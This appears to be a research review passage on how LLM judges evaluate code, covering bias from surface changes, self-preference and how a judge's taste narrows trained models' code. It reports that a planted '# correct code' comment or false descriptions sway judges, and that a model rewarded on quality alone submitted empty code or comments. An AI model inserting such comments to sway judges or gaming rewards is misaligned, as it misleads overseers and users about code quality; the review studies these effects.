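Comparing two versions of the same function avoids the differences between problems. Crupi and colleagues took the 236 Java and 96 Python functions that were correct and that both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had accepted. They edited each one by hand, using the first applicable change from a fixed list, to make a version that looked slightly different but did the same thing.

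| Change | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or the reverse | 59 | 3 |
| Swap the two branches of a condition | 45 | 23 |
| Swap two independent statements | 45 | 30 |
| Reverse the meaning of a true-or-false variable | 0 | 2 |
| Rename a variable to `var` | 42 | 23 |
| Insert code that has no effect | 45 | 15 |

A judge that understood the functions should have accepted all of the rewrites. GPT-4 accepted 79% of the Java rewrites and 64% of the Python ones, while GPT-3.5 accepted 54% and 46%.

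Some of the loss is probably noise. Every function had been accepted at the start, so an unstable verdict could only turn into a rejection. The paper gives no second verdict on the unchanged functions, which leaves unclear how many GPT-4 would have rejected if asked again. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict on 83.6% of code-writing pairs. If GPT-4 repeated its acceptances at that rate, noise would explain about 16 of the 21 points lost on Java and 16 of the 36 lost on Python. The judge and the task were different, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the Python loss is harder to dismiss as noise.

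Some of the rewrites also made the code worse. A statement that does nothing gives a careful reviewer reason to suspect a mistake, although the prompt asked only about correctness. GPT-4 rejected about 50 Java rewrites. Of all the Java rewrites, 45 contained useless code, so it could account for at most 45 of those rejections. In Python, useless code could account for at most 15 of about 35 rejections, and the uninformative name `var` for at most 23. The researchers don't break down the rejections by type of change, so the actual shares are unknown.

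The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4's verdicts are unstable, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 prefers familiar code. Swapping two independent statements barely changes how familiar a function looks, so a rejection after the swap would be a sign of instability. To detect a preference, the researchers would also have had to rewrite unusual functions in a common form and check whether GPT-4 accepted them more often.

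The researchers used a tool to plant a bug in each function. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both rejected at least 88% of the faulty versions, and GPT-4 rejected 97% of those in Python. The judges also rejected many harmless rewrites, so some of those rejections would have happened without the bug. The planted bugs were probably easier to find than models' own mistakes, since GPT-4 caught only half of the incorrect Java functions that models had written.

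### Six surface changes in five languages

Moon and colleagues used a larger set of programs, both correct and wrong. Including wrong programs let them tell whether a change that made the judge accept more correct programs had made it more accurate or only more lenient, since a more lenient judge would also accept more wrong ones.

They started with programs that people had submitted to beginners' contests on the site AtCoder. For each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they chose 200 problems with one correct and one wrong solution, which gave 2,000 programs in total. After removing all comments, they made six changes to each program, one at a time:

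- a comment stating "correct code";
- a comment stating that an expert wrote the program;
- a comment stating that a beginner wrote it and that it may contain mistakes;
- two or three comments that describe the program incorrectly;
- random names of 24 letters for all variables;
- a function that the program never uses.

With the first and fifth changes combined, the fee function from the introduction would begin like this:

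```python
# correct code
def fee(tqzvhmwpkdoxrbyneucjgsla, wmxkfeqzrotbpyhdnjuvcial):
    if tqzvhmwpkdoxrbyneucjgsla < 18 and wmxkfeqzrotbpyhdnjuvcial:
        return 0
```

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and all of them reasoned before giving a verdict. Moon and colleagues averaged three runs for each of the four commercial models to reduce noise. The next table shows the change in acceptance in percentage points, averaged over the six judges and five languages and calculated from the paper's full results.

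| Change | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" comment | +17.0 | +15.5 |
| Expert comment | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Beginner comment | −6.7 | −4.4 |
| Incorrect description | −21.2 | −9.5 |
| Random 24-letter names | +1.7 | +4.9 |
| One unused function | −1.4 | +1.4 |

The four comments make claims about the program but don't change its code, so their effects can't come from a preference for one way of writing it. The "correct code" comment raised the share of correct Python programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 64.2% to 82.8%, but it also raised the share of wrong ones it accepted from 19.3% to 34.7%. With the same comment, in a separate Python test, CodeLlama 34B accepted every correct program and 97.9% of the wrong ones.

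Incorrect descriptions had the largest effect, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. In one example, the judge accepted the false description and used it to justify rejecting a correct program. A reviewer should object to a comment that contradicts the code, but the judge's task was to decide whether the program did what it was supposed to do.

An author's style can produce effects like these only if the author habitually praises or misdescribes the code. The effects are relevant to self-preference in a narrower way, because a judge could favor a model whose comments sound more confident than another's, regardless of its idiom. Moon and colleagues didn't test ordinary, accurate comments or docstrings, so their results don't confirm the preference for documentation that Barkhordar and Thapa found.

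Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not more robust. Incorrect descriptions changed accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama 3.1 8B had accepted only 12.0% of correct Python programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate there could fall by at most 12 points. The "correct code" comment affected the smaller Llama model more, with an average change of 28.7 points, compared with 24.7 for the larger one.

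The average size of a change can also mislead, because it counts rises and falls alike as positive numbers, so chance variation alone would produce a value above zero. Moon and colleagues report an average size of 3.1 points for the unused function. When rises and falls can cancel, the average shift is −1.4 points for correct programs and +1.4 for wrong ones.

### Random names and unused functions

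Renaming with random names is the closest this experiment comes to testing familiarity, because a string of 24 random letters looks very unlike the usual names in public code. After renaming, acceptance rose slightly for correct programs and more for wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 84.3% of the correct Python programs, up from 79.7%, and 48.2% of the wrong ones, up from 36.5%. A judge with a strong preference for common names should have accepted fewer programs after renaming.

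Moon and colleagues then varied the length of the names from 1 to 48 letters, again using Gemini to judge Python code. Compared with the original names, single random letters made the judge slightly stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the leniency grew with length. The researchers suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication, and note that people may find such names harder to read.

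Another possibility is that meaningless names hide faults. If a program adds the tax twice, the mistake is easier to notice when the variable is called `tax`. A judge that can't follow the program finds fewer faults, real or imagined. This would explain why wrong programs gained most.

The result counts against a general preference for familiar names, but not necessarily against a preference for low perplexity. A long random name has many tokens, but a model can predict most of them when the name appears again. Perplexity could therefore rise less than expected, or even fall, as with the repeated branches of a longer fee function. Moon and colleagues report no perplexity figures, so their data can't show whether judges prefer low perplexity.

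Unused functions had a clearer effect when the researchers added more of them. The figures are again for Gemini on Python.

| Unused functions | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions lengthened the average correct program from 327 to 1,938 characters. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length. Long names also lengthen a program, so a preference for longer code could explain both results.

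The researchers took the unused functions from correct solutions to other contest problems, so they were competent, ordinary code. A judge that liked familiar code might also have rated the whole program higher because of them. To check this, the researchers would need to add equally long functions written in an unusual style. Without that comparison, the result shows that irrelevant code sways the judge, but not whether familiarity is part of the reason.

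### Asking the judge to write tests

Moon and colleagues tried one remedy, again with Gemini on Python. They had the judge write at least three test cases from the task description, then work through the program with those cases, without running them, before giving its verdict.

This made the judge less affected by some comments. Incorrect descriptions now lowered its acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.9, and the beginner comment now had almost no effect. But the "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 before, and random names still raised it by 5.7. Each also still raised acceptance of wrong programs by about 7 points.

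On programs without any surface change, the remedy lowered the judge's acceptance of correct code from 79.7% to 63.8%, a larger drop than any of the six changes had caused for this judge on Python. The judge also rejected more wrong programs, but its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Removing comments before judging would prevent the four comment effects without this loss of accuracy, and running the tests would mean the judge didn't have to guess their results.

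The judges in the two studies date from 2023 to early 2025, so the effects may differ in size for current judges. Zhao and colleagues took their pairs from *CodeJudgeBench*, a benchmark on which Jiang, Chen and colleagues evaluated 26 judges. Testing newer judges on those pairs with the same surface changes would show whether they are harder to sway.

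## Whether clearer but unconventional code loses

Random names and unused functions make a program look odd without making it clearer, so they can't show how judges treat code that is both unusual and clear. To support the claim that such code loses, a study would need to show that judges choose the more conventional of two correct programs for the same task even when programmers understand the other more easily. No published study appears to show this. The nearest evidence comes from Mittal and colleagues, who compared developers' choices with those of judges and estimated which qualities influenced each.

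### How TRACE compares developers with judges

Mittal and colleagues call their method TRACE. They started from about 500 comparisons in each of three settings, and in each comparison a developer chose between two candidates written by models. In completions, the developer was working in an editor and inserted one of two continuations of a file. In edits, the developer highlighted some code and described a change. In chat, the developer asked for help with code.

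Thirteen judges then chose between the same candidates, which were presented in both orders. Seven were general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four were models trained for judging, and two were reward models.

To explain the choices, the researchers drew up ten criteria for each setting. GPT-4o described how the candidates differed in 90 samples, three engineers wrote down the reasons for their preferences in 30, and a model merged the two lists. GPT-5.1 then compared every pair on every criterion. Its score *s* is 1 if candidate B meets the criterion better, −1 if candidate A does, and 0 if they are equal or the answer changed when the candidates swapped places.

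The last step is a logistic regression, which estimates how much each criterion affects the odds that someone picks B. Without a constant term, it has the form

$$P(B\text{ chosen})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 s_1+\dots+\beta_{10}s_{10})}}.$$

The researchers fitted one set of weights β to the developers' choices and a separate set to each judge's. Suppose clarity has a weight of 0.6 for developers and 0.1 for a judge. If two candidates differ only in clarity, developers pick the clearer one 65% of the time and the judge picks it 52% of the time. The judge *underweights* clarity by 0.5, although it still slightly prefers the clearer candidate.

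### What the judges weigh differently

The best judge for each task agreed with developers on 68.1% of completions, 67.4% of chat answers and 56.1% of edits, which is 6 to 18 points better than guessing. These figures cover only the pairs on which the judge made the same choice in both orders. The best judge in chat, Atla Selene 1, is a model trained for judging. Its accuracy over all chat pairs was 24.4%, which makes sense only if verdicts that changed with the order count as errors. If so, it made the same choice in both orders on about 36% of the pairs.

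The judges as a group differed significantly from developers on eight of the 30 criteria. Judges gave less weight than developers to explicitness and clarity in completions and edits, and to domain-specific detail and technical creativity in chat. They gave more weight to functional logic in completions and to explanations of the code in chat. The next table lists the criteria most relevant to unconventional code and how many individual judges differed significantly from developers on each.

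| Setting | Criterion | What scores low | Judges that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Explicitness and clarity | Obscure code | 5 underweight it |
| Completions | Creativity and innovation | Standard patterns | 1 underweights it |
| Chat | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity | Generic, conventional solutions | 3 underweight it |
| Edits | Explicitness and clarity | Sparse documentation | 2 underweight it, 1 overweights it |
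| Edits | Conformance to standards | Non-standard approaches | 1 overweights it |

The gap in clarity is weak evidence about convention. The researchers' example of clear code in completions is `user_count = len(users)`, and their obscure version is `uc = len(u)`. The clear line is also the more conventional one, so a judge that ignores the difference isn't favoring convention over clarity.

The chat criterion comes closer, because conventional solutions score low on it. Developers rewarded unconventional solutions more than o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and Prometheus 2 did. But the criterion combines creativity with knowledge of the subject, so a developer with a database problem may prefer an answer that uses the right kind of index because it solves the problem better rather than because it is unusual. On each of the two criteria that deal most directly with standard practice, only one of the 13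 judges differed significantly from developers. Atla Selene 1 differed on creativity in completions, and GPT-4o on standards in edits.

Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. With 13 judges and 30 criteria, there are 390 comparisons. About 20 would look significant at the usual 5% level even if judges and developers had identical weights. Mittal and colleagues found 35 significant gaps. For edits, they found six among 130 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

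The test for individual judges also treats the developers' weights as exact, although these too are estimates from about 500 choices. If developers' true weight for clarity were 0.3 but the estimate were 0.6, every judge would seem to underweight clarity by an extra 0.3, and averaging over the judges would not remove the error. A second set of developers' choices would show whether the gap is real.

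### The stockSpan example

In one pair of completions that illustrates a disagreement, the task is to write `stockSpan`, a function that takes a list of daily stock prices. For each day, it counts the consecutive days, ending with that day, on which the price was no higher than that day's. For prices of 100, 80 and 90, the answers are 1, 1 and 2.

Both candidates loop through the days, and one treats the first day like any other. The other records the first answer, which is always 1, and starts the loop on the second day. GPT-5.1 scored the separate first step as clearer and the uniform loop as closer to the expected logic. The developer chose the version with the separate first step. Of the eight judges whose choice stayed the same after the swap, five chose the uniform loop and three agreed with the developer.

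A five-to-three split is close to even, and neither version is unconventional. The clarity score is also open to dispute, because a loop without a special case gives the reader less to check. The judges may also have had a practical reason for their choice, because writing the first answer before the loop could make the program fail if the list of prices is empty.

### Why TRACE can't settle the claim

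TRACE has no measure of how unusual a solution is, so its regression can't separate a judge's preference for common code from its other preferences. The clarity scores also come from a language model, GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 rates familiar code as clearer, those scores partly measure familiarity. The scores were consistent when the researchers repeated the scoring (a correlation of 0.91), but they could still be biased in the same way each time.

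The developers' choices are also a rough guide to clarity. A developer who inserts a completion may like its names, its brevity or the way it fits the rest of the file. Annotators often disagreed with these choices, though 30 shared examples are too few to estimate the rate precisely. For edits, the 95% confidence interval for annotators' agreement with developers is about 49% to 81%, so it is unclear how far above chance even a perfect judge could score.

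### Correct code that judges reject

A judge can also penalize an unusual solution by calling it wrong. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often five judges reject correct code when given only the task description and the program. They used the reference solutions from three collections of programming problems, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired each solution with a faulty version.

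Each judge was tested with three prompts. The simplest called for only a yes or no on whether the code met the requirement. Another also called for a short explanation, and the most elaborate called for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that each judge rejected under each prompt, in that order.

| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP |
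|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 58.5% → 73.2% | 35.9% → 74.1% → 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 34.1% → 36.0% | 58.5% → 55.7% → 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 23.2% → 34.1% | 34.7% → 35.1% → 39.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 31.1% → 48.8% | 60.9% → 47.8% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 86.6% → 84.1% | 74.7% → 91.9% → 88.2% |

All five judges rejected more correct programs with the most elaborate prompt than with the simplest. Smaller differences may be unreliable, because Claude's rate on HumanEval with the same elaborate prompt is 36.0% in one set of results and 46.0% in another. Some rejections may be reasonable, since a brief task description can allow behavior that differs from the reference solution.

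Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference on code, which seems to conflict with these results. The order of the answer may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while Jin and Chen's most elaborate prompt asked for the verdict first. A model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't correct it. But a request to explain and fix faults may still affect the verdict by leading the model to expect faults.

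The judges' stated reasons give little support to the idea that they reject code for its unusual style. Among 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48.2% alleged a logic error, 14.1% added a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% alleged a boundary error and 11.7% misread the task. Complaints about readability and style were rare. A judge might still call a program illogical because its form is unfamiliar, just as GPT-4 rejected some equivalent rewrites of functions it had accepted. But Jin and Chen didn't compare common and unusual solutions to the same problem. Their reference solutions come from widely used public collections, so many were probably familiar to the judges, who rejected them anyway.

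Jin and Chen also tried running the judge's proposed fix alongside the original program. If both passed the tests and gave the same results, the fix was unnecessary, and they overturned the rejection. With this check, GPT-4o's rejection rate on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%. Part of this drop follows from the setup, because the reference solutions already pass the benchmark's tests. The check would protect an unusual program from a false claim that it doesn't work, but not from a judge that finds it less readable.

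### The case for convention

A judge may be right to mark unusual code down even when the code is correct and clear in itself, because teams read it alongside many other functions. If 19 of a club's 20 fee functions are chains of conditions and one is a table, a programmer who knows the pattern can read each chain quickly but has to stop at the table. Consistent code is also easier to search. Someone who wants to change the age limit for seniors can search the project for `age < 65` and will find every chain, but not the table, where 65 is just a number in a row.

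Programmers in the experiment understood less predictable snippets more slowly and less accurately, and other evidence suggests that people also rate such code as less readable. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) built a model that predicts people's readability ratings for 1,100 pieces of code. Five of its 11 measures express how hard names, constants and other parts of the code are for a language model to predict. In every version of the model, less predictable code got a lower predicted rating. With all 11 measures, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.63 with people's ratings.

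One of their examples is a compact function that finds the day of the week by storing an offset for each month as a character in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest mark. Like the fee table, it looks up values instead of branching, but its values are hard to recognize as characters in a string, while the fee table lists them in rows. A judge that marks down both programs for being unusual is right about the day-of-the-week function but may be wrong about the fee table.

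Experiments suggest that conventional code is not always easier for people to modify. *Automated Refactoring of Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (2025) cites work by Zid and colleagues on two compact ways of writing Python. Programmers found ordinary step-by-step code easier to modify than complex lambdas, which are small unnamed functions inside an expression. But they found complex comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression, easier to modify than the equivalent step-by-step code. A rule that always favored either form would therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

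Conventions also differ between projects. Mittal and colleagues suggest that developers consider their team's conventions when they accept a completion, while a judge has only the code in the prompt. If the club keeps all its prices in tables, a chain of conditions is the unconventional choice. A judge that learned what normal code looks like from public projects may penalize a programmer for following the team's practice. Giving the judge several neighboring functions or the team's style guide would make its penalty easier to justify.

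### Human reviewers can be wrong too

Developers' approval doesn't prove that code is good. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests by people and by AI agents in popular Python projects. In one project, they compared each new function with the existing ones and recorded the highest similarity for each pull request. These highest scores averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, which suggests that agents more often rewrote functions they could have reused.

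Across all the projects, a language model classified the emotions in reviewers' comments. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI-written code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant.

They didn't test that explanation. Reviewers may just be less inclined to get angry at a machine, or the agents may have received easier tasks. The emotion classifier was trained on general English, so it may also misread technical comments. Because the redundancy figures come from a single project, they can't show that the reviewers who wrote friendly comments had overlooked duplicated code. The possibility still matters for any study of judges, because if familiar-looking code also sways people, their preferences can't serve as the standard for clarity.

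People also misjudge their own understanding. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues in which 63 people said whether they understood a piece of Java code and then answered questions about it. In 19.3% of cases, undergraduates thought they had understood the code but answered at most one question correctly. People's ratings of readability also didn't consistently agree, according to *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024). A test of the claim should therefore measure what programmers can do with the code.

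### A direct test

The fee functions show what such a test would involve. Besides the chain and the table, it could include a third version that is unusual and probably hard to read:

```python
def fee(age, member):
    return [5, 0, 20, 12, 10, 6][2 * ((age >= 18) + (age >= 65)) + member]
```

This version works because Python counts true as 1 and false as 0, so the calculation gives the position of the right price in the list. A judge may prefer the chain because this version is rare or because it is hard to understand. Comparing the chain with the table is more useful, provided programmers find the table easier to understand.

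To find out, researchers would give each programmer only one version of the code, since anyone who has understood one version already knows the answers for the others. The programmer would work out what a 17-year-old member pays, find a planted mistake, and add a reduced price for people under 25, while the researchers recorded the time and errors. They should repeat the tasks with a second price list, because an unusual layout may take longer at first but save time later.

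To measure rarity, researchers could collect many solutions to the same task from people and from several models, and count how many use a chain, a table or something else. They could also measure each program's perplexity. Neither figure should affect the clarity score, which comes only from the programmers.

The test also needs common code that people find confusing. In *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) used pairs of equivalent C++ snippets in which one snippet contained an atom of confusion. They cite a study of 14 large C and C++ projects that found such an atom every 23 lines on average, so confusing code can be common. They asked models to explain the snippets, predict their output and rewrite them, but not to choose the better one of a pair. A study of judges could count how common each version is and reuse the pairs in which the clearer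 version is rarer.

Judges from several model families would then compare the programs in both orders. People or models from other families should write the programs, so that self-preference plays no part. The two programs in a pair should have similar length and the same documentation. The experimenters should tell the judges that both programs are correct and ask which one a programmer new to the project would understand and change more easily. A separate run could add the project's other functions to the prompt, to test whether judges adapt to local convention.

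The analysis has to keep clarity and rarity apart. Let *C* be how much clearer the table is than the chain, according to the programmers' results, and *R* how much rarer it is. A simple model of the judge's choice is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{table chosen})}{P(\text{chain chosen})}=a\,C-b\,R,$$

where *a* is the judge's reward for clarity and *b* its penalty for rarity. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. If the table is one unit clearer and one unit rarer, the judge chooses it 62% of the time, so the clearer program wins despite the penalty. If it is three units rarer, the judge chooses it only 38% of the time.

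The claim therefore holds only if judges choose the clearer program less than half the time in pairs where it is also the rarer one. A positive *b* alone would not prove this. If the true rate were 40%, a study would need about 200 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50%. Each pair must contain different programs, because asking a judge about the fee functions 200 times would only measure its preference between those functions.

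## How a judge's preference changes the code that models write

A judge with a slight preference for familiar code may do little harm in a single review. But developers also use judges to choose a model's training examples or to supply its reward. The preference can then build up, because each round of training starts from the code that the judge favored in the previous round.

### Choosing the training examples

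Suppose a model's solutions are all correct and 70% of them are conventional, meaning that they use the familiar idiom. For each task, a developer draws two solutions and keeps the one the judge picks. Both are conventional in 49% of pairs and both are unconventional in 9%, so the judge's taste matters only in the other 42%. If the judge picks the conventional program in 60% of these mixed pairs, the conventional share of the kept programs is

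$$0.49 + 0.60\times 0.42 = 0.742.$$

More generally, if *p* is the current share and *w* is how often the judge picks the conventional program in a mixed pair, the new share is

$$p' = p + (2w-1)\,p\,(1-p).$$

If the developer trains the model on the kept programs and the model reproduces the share found in them, that share rises to 78.0% after a second round, 81.5% after a third and 95.3% after a tenth. Growth slows as mixed pairs become rarer, but the share never falls.

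Drawing more candidates speeds this up. If the judge runs a knockout among eight solutions, the winner is conventional 81.5% of the time after one round of training, because each of the three stages repeats the calculation above.

The 60% is an invented figure, and the result also depends on several assumptions:

- **Every task has the same mix.** If half the tasks had only conventional solutions and the other half had 40%, the average would still be 70%. But there would be fewer mixed pairs, and one round would give 72.4%.
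- **The model trains only on its own output.** If half of each round's examples came from an outside source that stayed at 70%, the share would level off at about 74%.
- **The model copies the share exactly.** *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can end up either less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.
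- **The judge's preference stays the same.** This is plausible for the systems described in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), where a frozen copy of a model judges the model's own code. A judge that trained on the selected code might come to prefer it more strongly.

### Rewarding predictable code

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives what happens when a reward includes a bonus for typical text. The derivation is about human preferences, but the same mathematics applies to a model judge.

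Let π₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the starting model gives output *y* for task *x*, and let *q* be the output's true quality. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+a\log\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

where a positive *a* favors predictable outputs. Training looks for a new model π that earns a high reward without moving far from the starting model. It maximizes the average of *r* minus *b* times the average of log(π/π₀), where *b* sets how strongly training holds the new model near the old one. The two terms combine into

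$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[r-b\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]=-b\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0\,e^{r/b}}\right].$$

The right-hand side is largest when π is proportional to π₀e^(r/b). Substituting the reward turns the bonus into an extra power of π₀:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+a/b}\;e^{\,q(x,y)/b}.$$

Suppose the starting model answers the fee task with either the chain of conditions, with probability 0.7, or the lookup table, with probability 0.3. If the two answers are equally good and *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the exponent is 2. The weights become 0.49 and 0.09, so the trained model writes the chain 84.5% of the time.

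A large enough difference in quality can offset the bonus, so a clearer but unconventional program can still become the more likely one. In this example, the table's quality must exceed the chain's by about 0.085 to make the two equally likely without the bonus, and by about 0.17, twice as much, with it.

To estimate *a*, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful. They estimated *a* at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure predictability and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. An answer with a one-standard-deviation lead in predictability had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful, close to the 60% in the selection example.

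These estimates can't be put directly into the formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. With *b* at 0.1, inserting 0.57 gives an exponent of 6.7 and raises the chain's share from 70% to 99.7%. But if both programs are 100 tokens long, a bonus of 0.57 per unit of average log-probability equals 0.0057 per unit of total log-probability. The exponent is then 1.06, and the chain's share rises to 71.0%. The data support a preference for typical text, but they don't show how much it would reduce the variety of a model's code.

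The preference may also be partly justified, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but this test did not control for correctness. GPT-4, rather than people, labeled one of these datasets. The closest evidence about judges is the earlier finding that four of six favored predictable chat answers more strongly than people did.

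### Code models trained on a judge's verdicts

Early evidence that a model's bias can reinforce itself came from text and mathematics tasks. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model criticizes its own answer and then revises it. They tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, on translation, constrained writing and mathematical reasoning. Refinement made the output more fluent and easier to understand, but it also made the models overrate their own work more. The bias was smaller in larger models and with accurate outside feedback.

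The same thing may not happen with code. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges' general written critiques did little to help models refine code. Training a model on a judge's scores is a more direct way to change the code it writes. As an example, their review cites *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with CodeLlama-7B.

Weyssow and colleagues collected four answers to each of 10,000 programming requests, using models drawn at random from a pool of 14. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities, which included readability and coding style. The style criterion rewarded idiomatic practice, and the readability rubric gave its lowest grade to code with "little to no helpful comments". The judge's instructions therefore included some preference for familiar, documented code.

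The judge, GPT-3.5, rated GPT-4-Turbo highest on average and itself second. Weyssow and colleagues say that a trained model is less likely to imitate a single source because other models supplied the top-rated answer for 73% of the requests. But the two GPT models made up 14% of the pool and supplied 27% of the top answers, though this may be because they wrote better code.

The researchers first trained CodeLlama-7B on about 96,000 answers written by GPT-4 (*supervised fine-tuning*). They then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each of 9,500 requests using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows the average scores out of 10 from two judges, both of which used GPT-4-Turbo's answers as references, and the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt.

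| Version of CodeLlama-7B | GPT-3.5's score | GPT-4-Turbo's score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2% |
| DPO only | 6.79 | 5.08 | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1% |

Adding DPO to the fine-tuned model raised its score by 1.25 points with GPT-3.5, the judge that had labeled the training data, but by only 0.01 with the other judge. It also lowered the share of problems solved by 8 percentage points. The model seems to have learned what GPT-3.5 rewards, which may not be what makes code better. The final model still solves more problems than the original, but that gain came from fine-tuning.

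Two of the researchers rated 100 of the final model's answers, and their readability ratings agreed more closely with GPT-3.5's than with GPT-4's. The gain under GPT-3.5 could therefore be partly real. But the two researchers did not rate the model's answers from before DPO, so we can't tell from their ratings whether DPO improved the code.

Weyssow and colleagues did not measure whether the model's code became less varied. Such side effects often go unmeasured. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving model-written code, found that only 15 of 124 studies measured qualities other than those they set out to improve. It also found no well-documented study that rewarded a model with a trained judge of readability and then checked the result with independent measures.

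### Variety before and after training

Studies that measure variety cover training in general, not training on a judge's taste in code. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that tuning models on preferences substantially reduced the variety of wording and syntax in their programs. But variety in meaning rose when the researchers counted only valid programs, because the tuned models wrote more of them. So a model can solve problems in more ways overall while writing code in a more uniform style.

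Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced how the answers of Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, lost variety during training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks, three of which involved code.

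| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | only stage | 93% |

The Instruct version lost much more variety than Think during DPO, and its preference data included pairs that a GPT model had judged. This is consistent with a judge's preferences reducing variety, but Think had little variety left by then, and the two datasets differed in other ways. The largest loss came when Think was fine-tuned on the answers of just two other models, so imitating a few sources can reduce variety even without a judge.

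Some of the loss in diversity is desirable because it comes from wrong answers disappearing. On the MBPP programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the loss to correct programs becoming more alike.

### What opposes narrowing

Rewards based on tests treat all passing programs alike, so *a* is zero in the formula. Every passing program gets the same boost, and the chain and the table keep their original ratio of 7 to 3. This holds only if training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no such penalty, and on a set of math problems it removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the reward concentrated the model on the most common correct strategy.

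A judge can also supply a reward without grading style. In *PIPer* (2025), GPT-4.1 predicts whether a script will set up a software project correctly, and that prediction is the reward. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns, 2025) uses a library of code-quality measures instead of a judge. Fixed measures avoid a judge's preferences, but they may favor other conventions, and a model can exploit them. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes REAL, a system in which rewarding quality alone led the model to submit empty code or comments. Tests help prevent this.

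Developers can also draw more varied candidates. Zhang and colleagues' method, *verbalized sampling*, has a model write several answers and give a probability for each. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method worked no better than asking for all the answers. More varied candidates also don't remove the judge's preference. If they lowered the share of conventional code to 50%, the judge in the selection example would still raise it to 55%.

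Changing the selection rule addresses that problem more directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, a method that deliberately keeps good answers that are rare. For code, a developer could keep every program that passes the tests and meets a minimum standard of clarity, then choose the less common ones. Without a sound measure of clarity, however, this method would reward programs just for being unusual.

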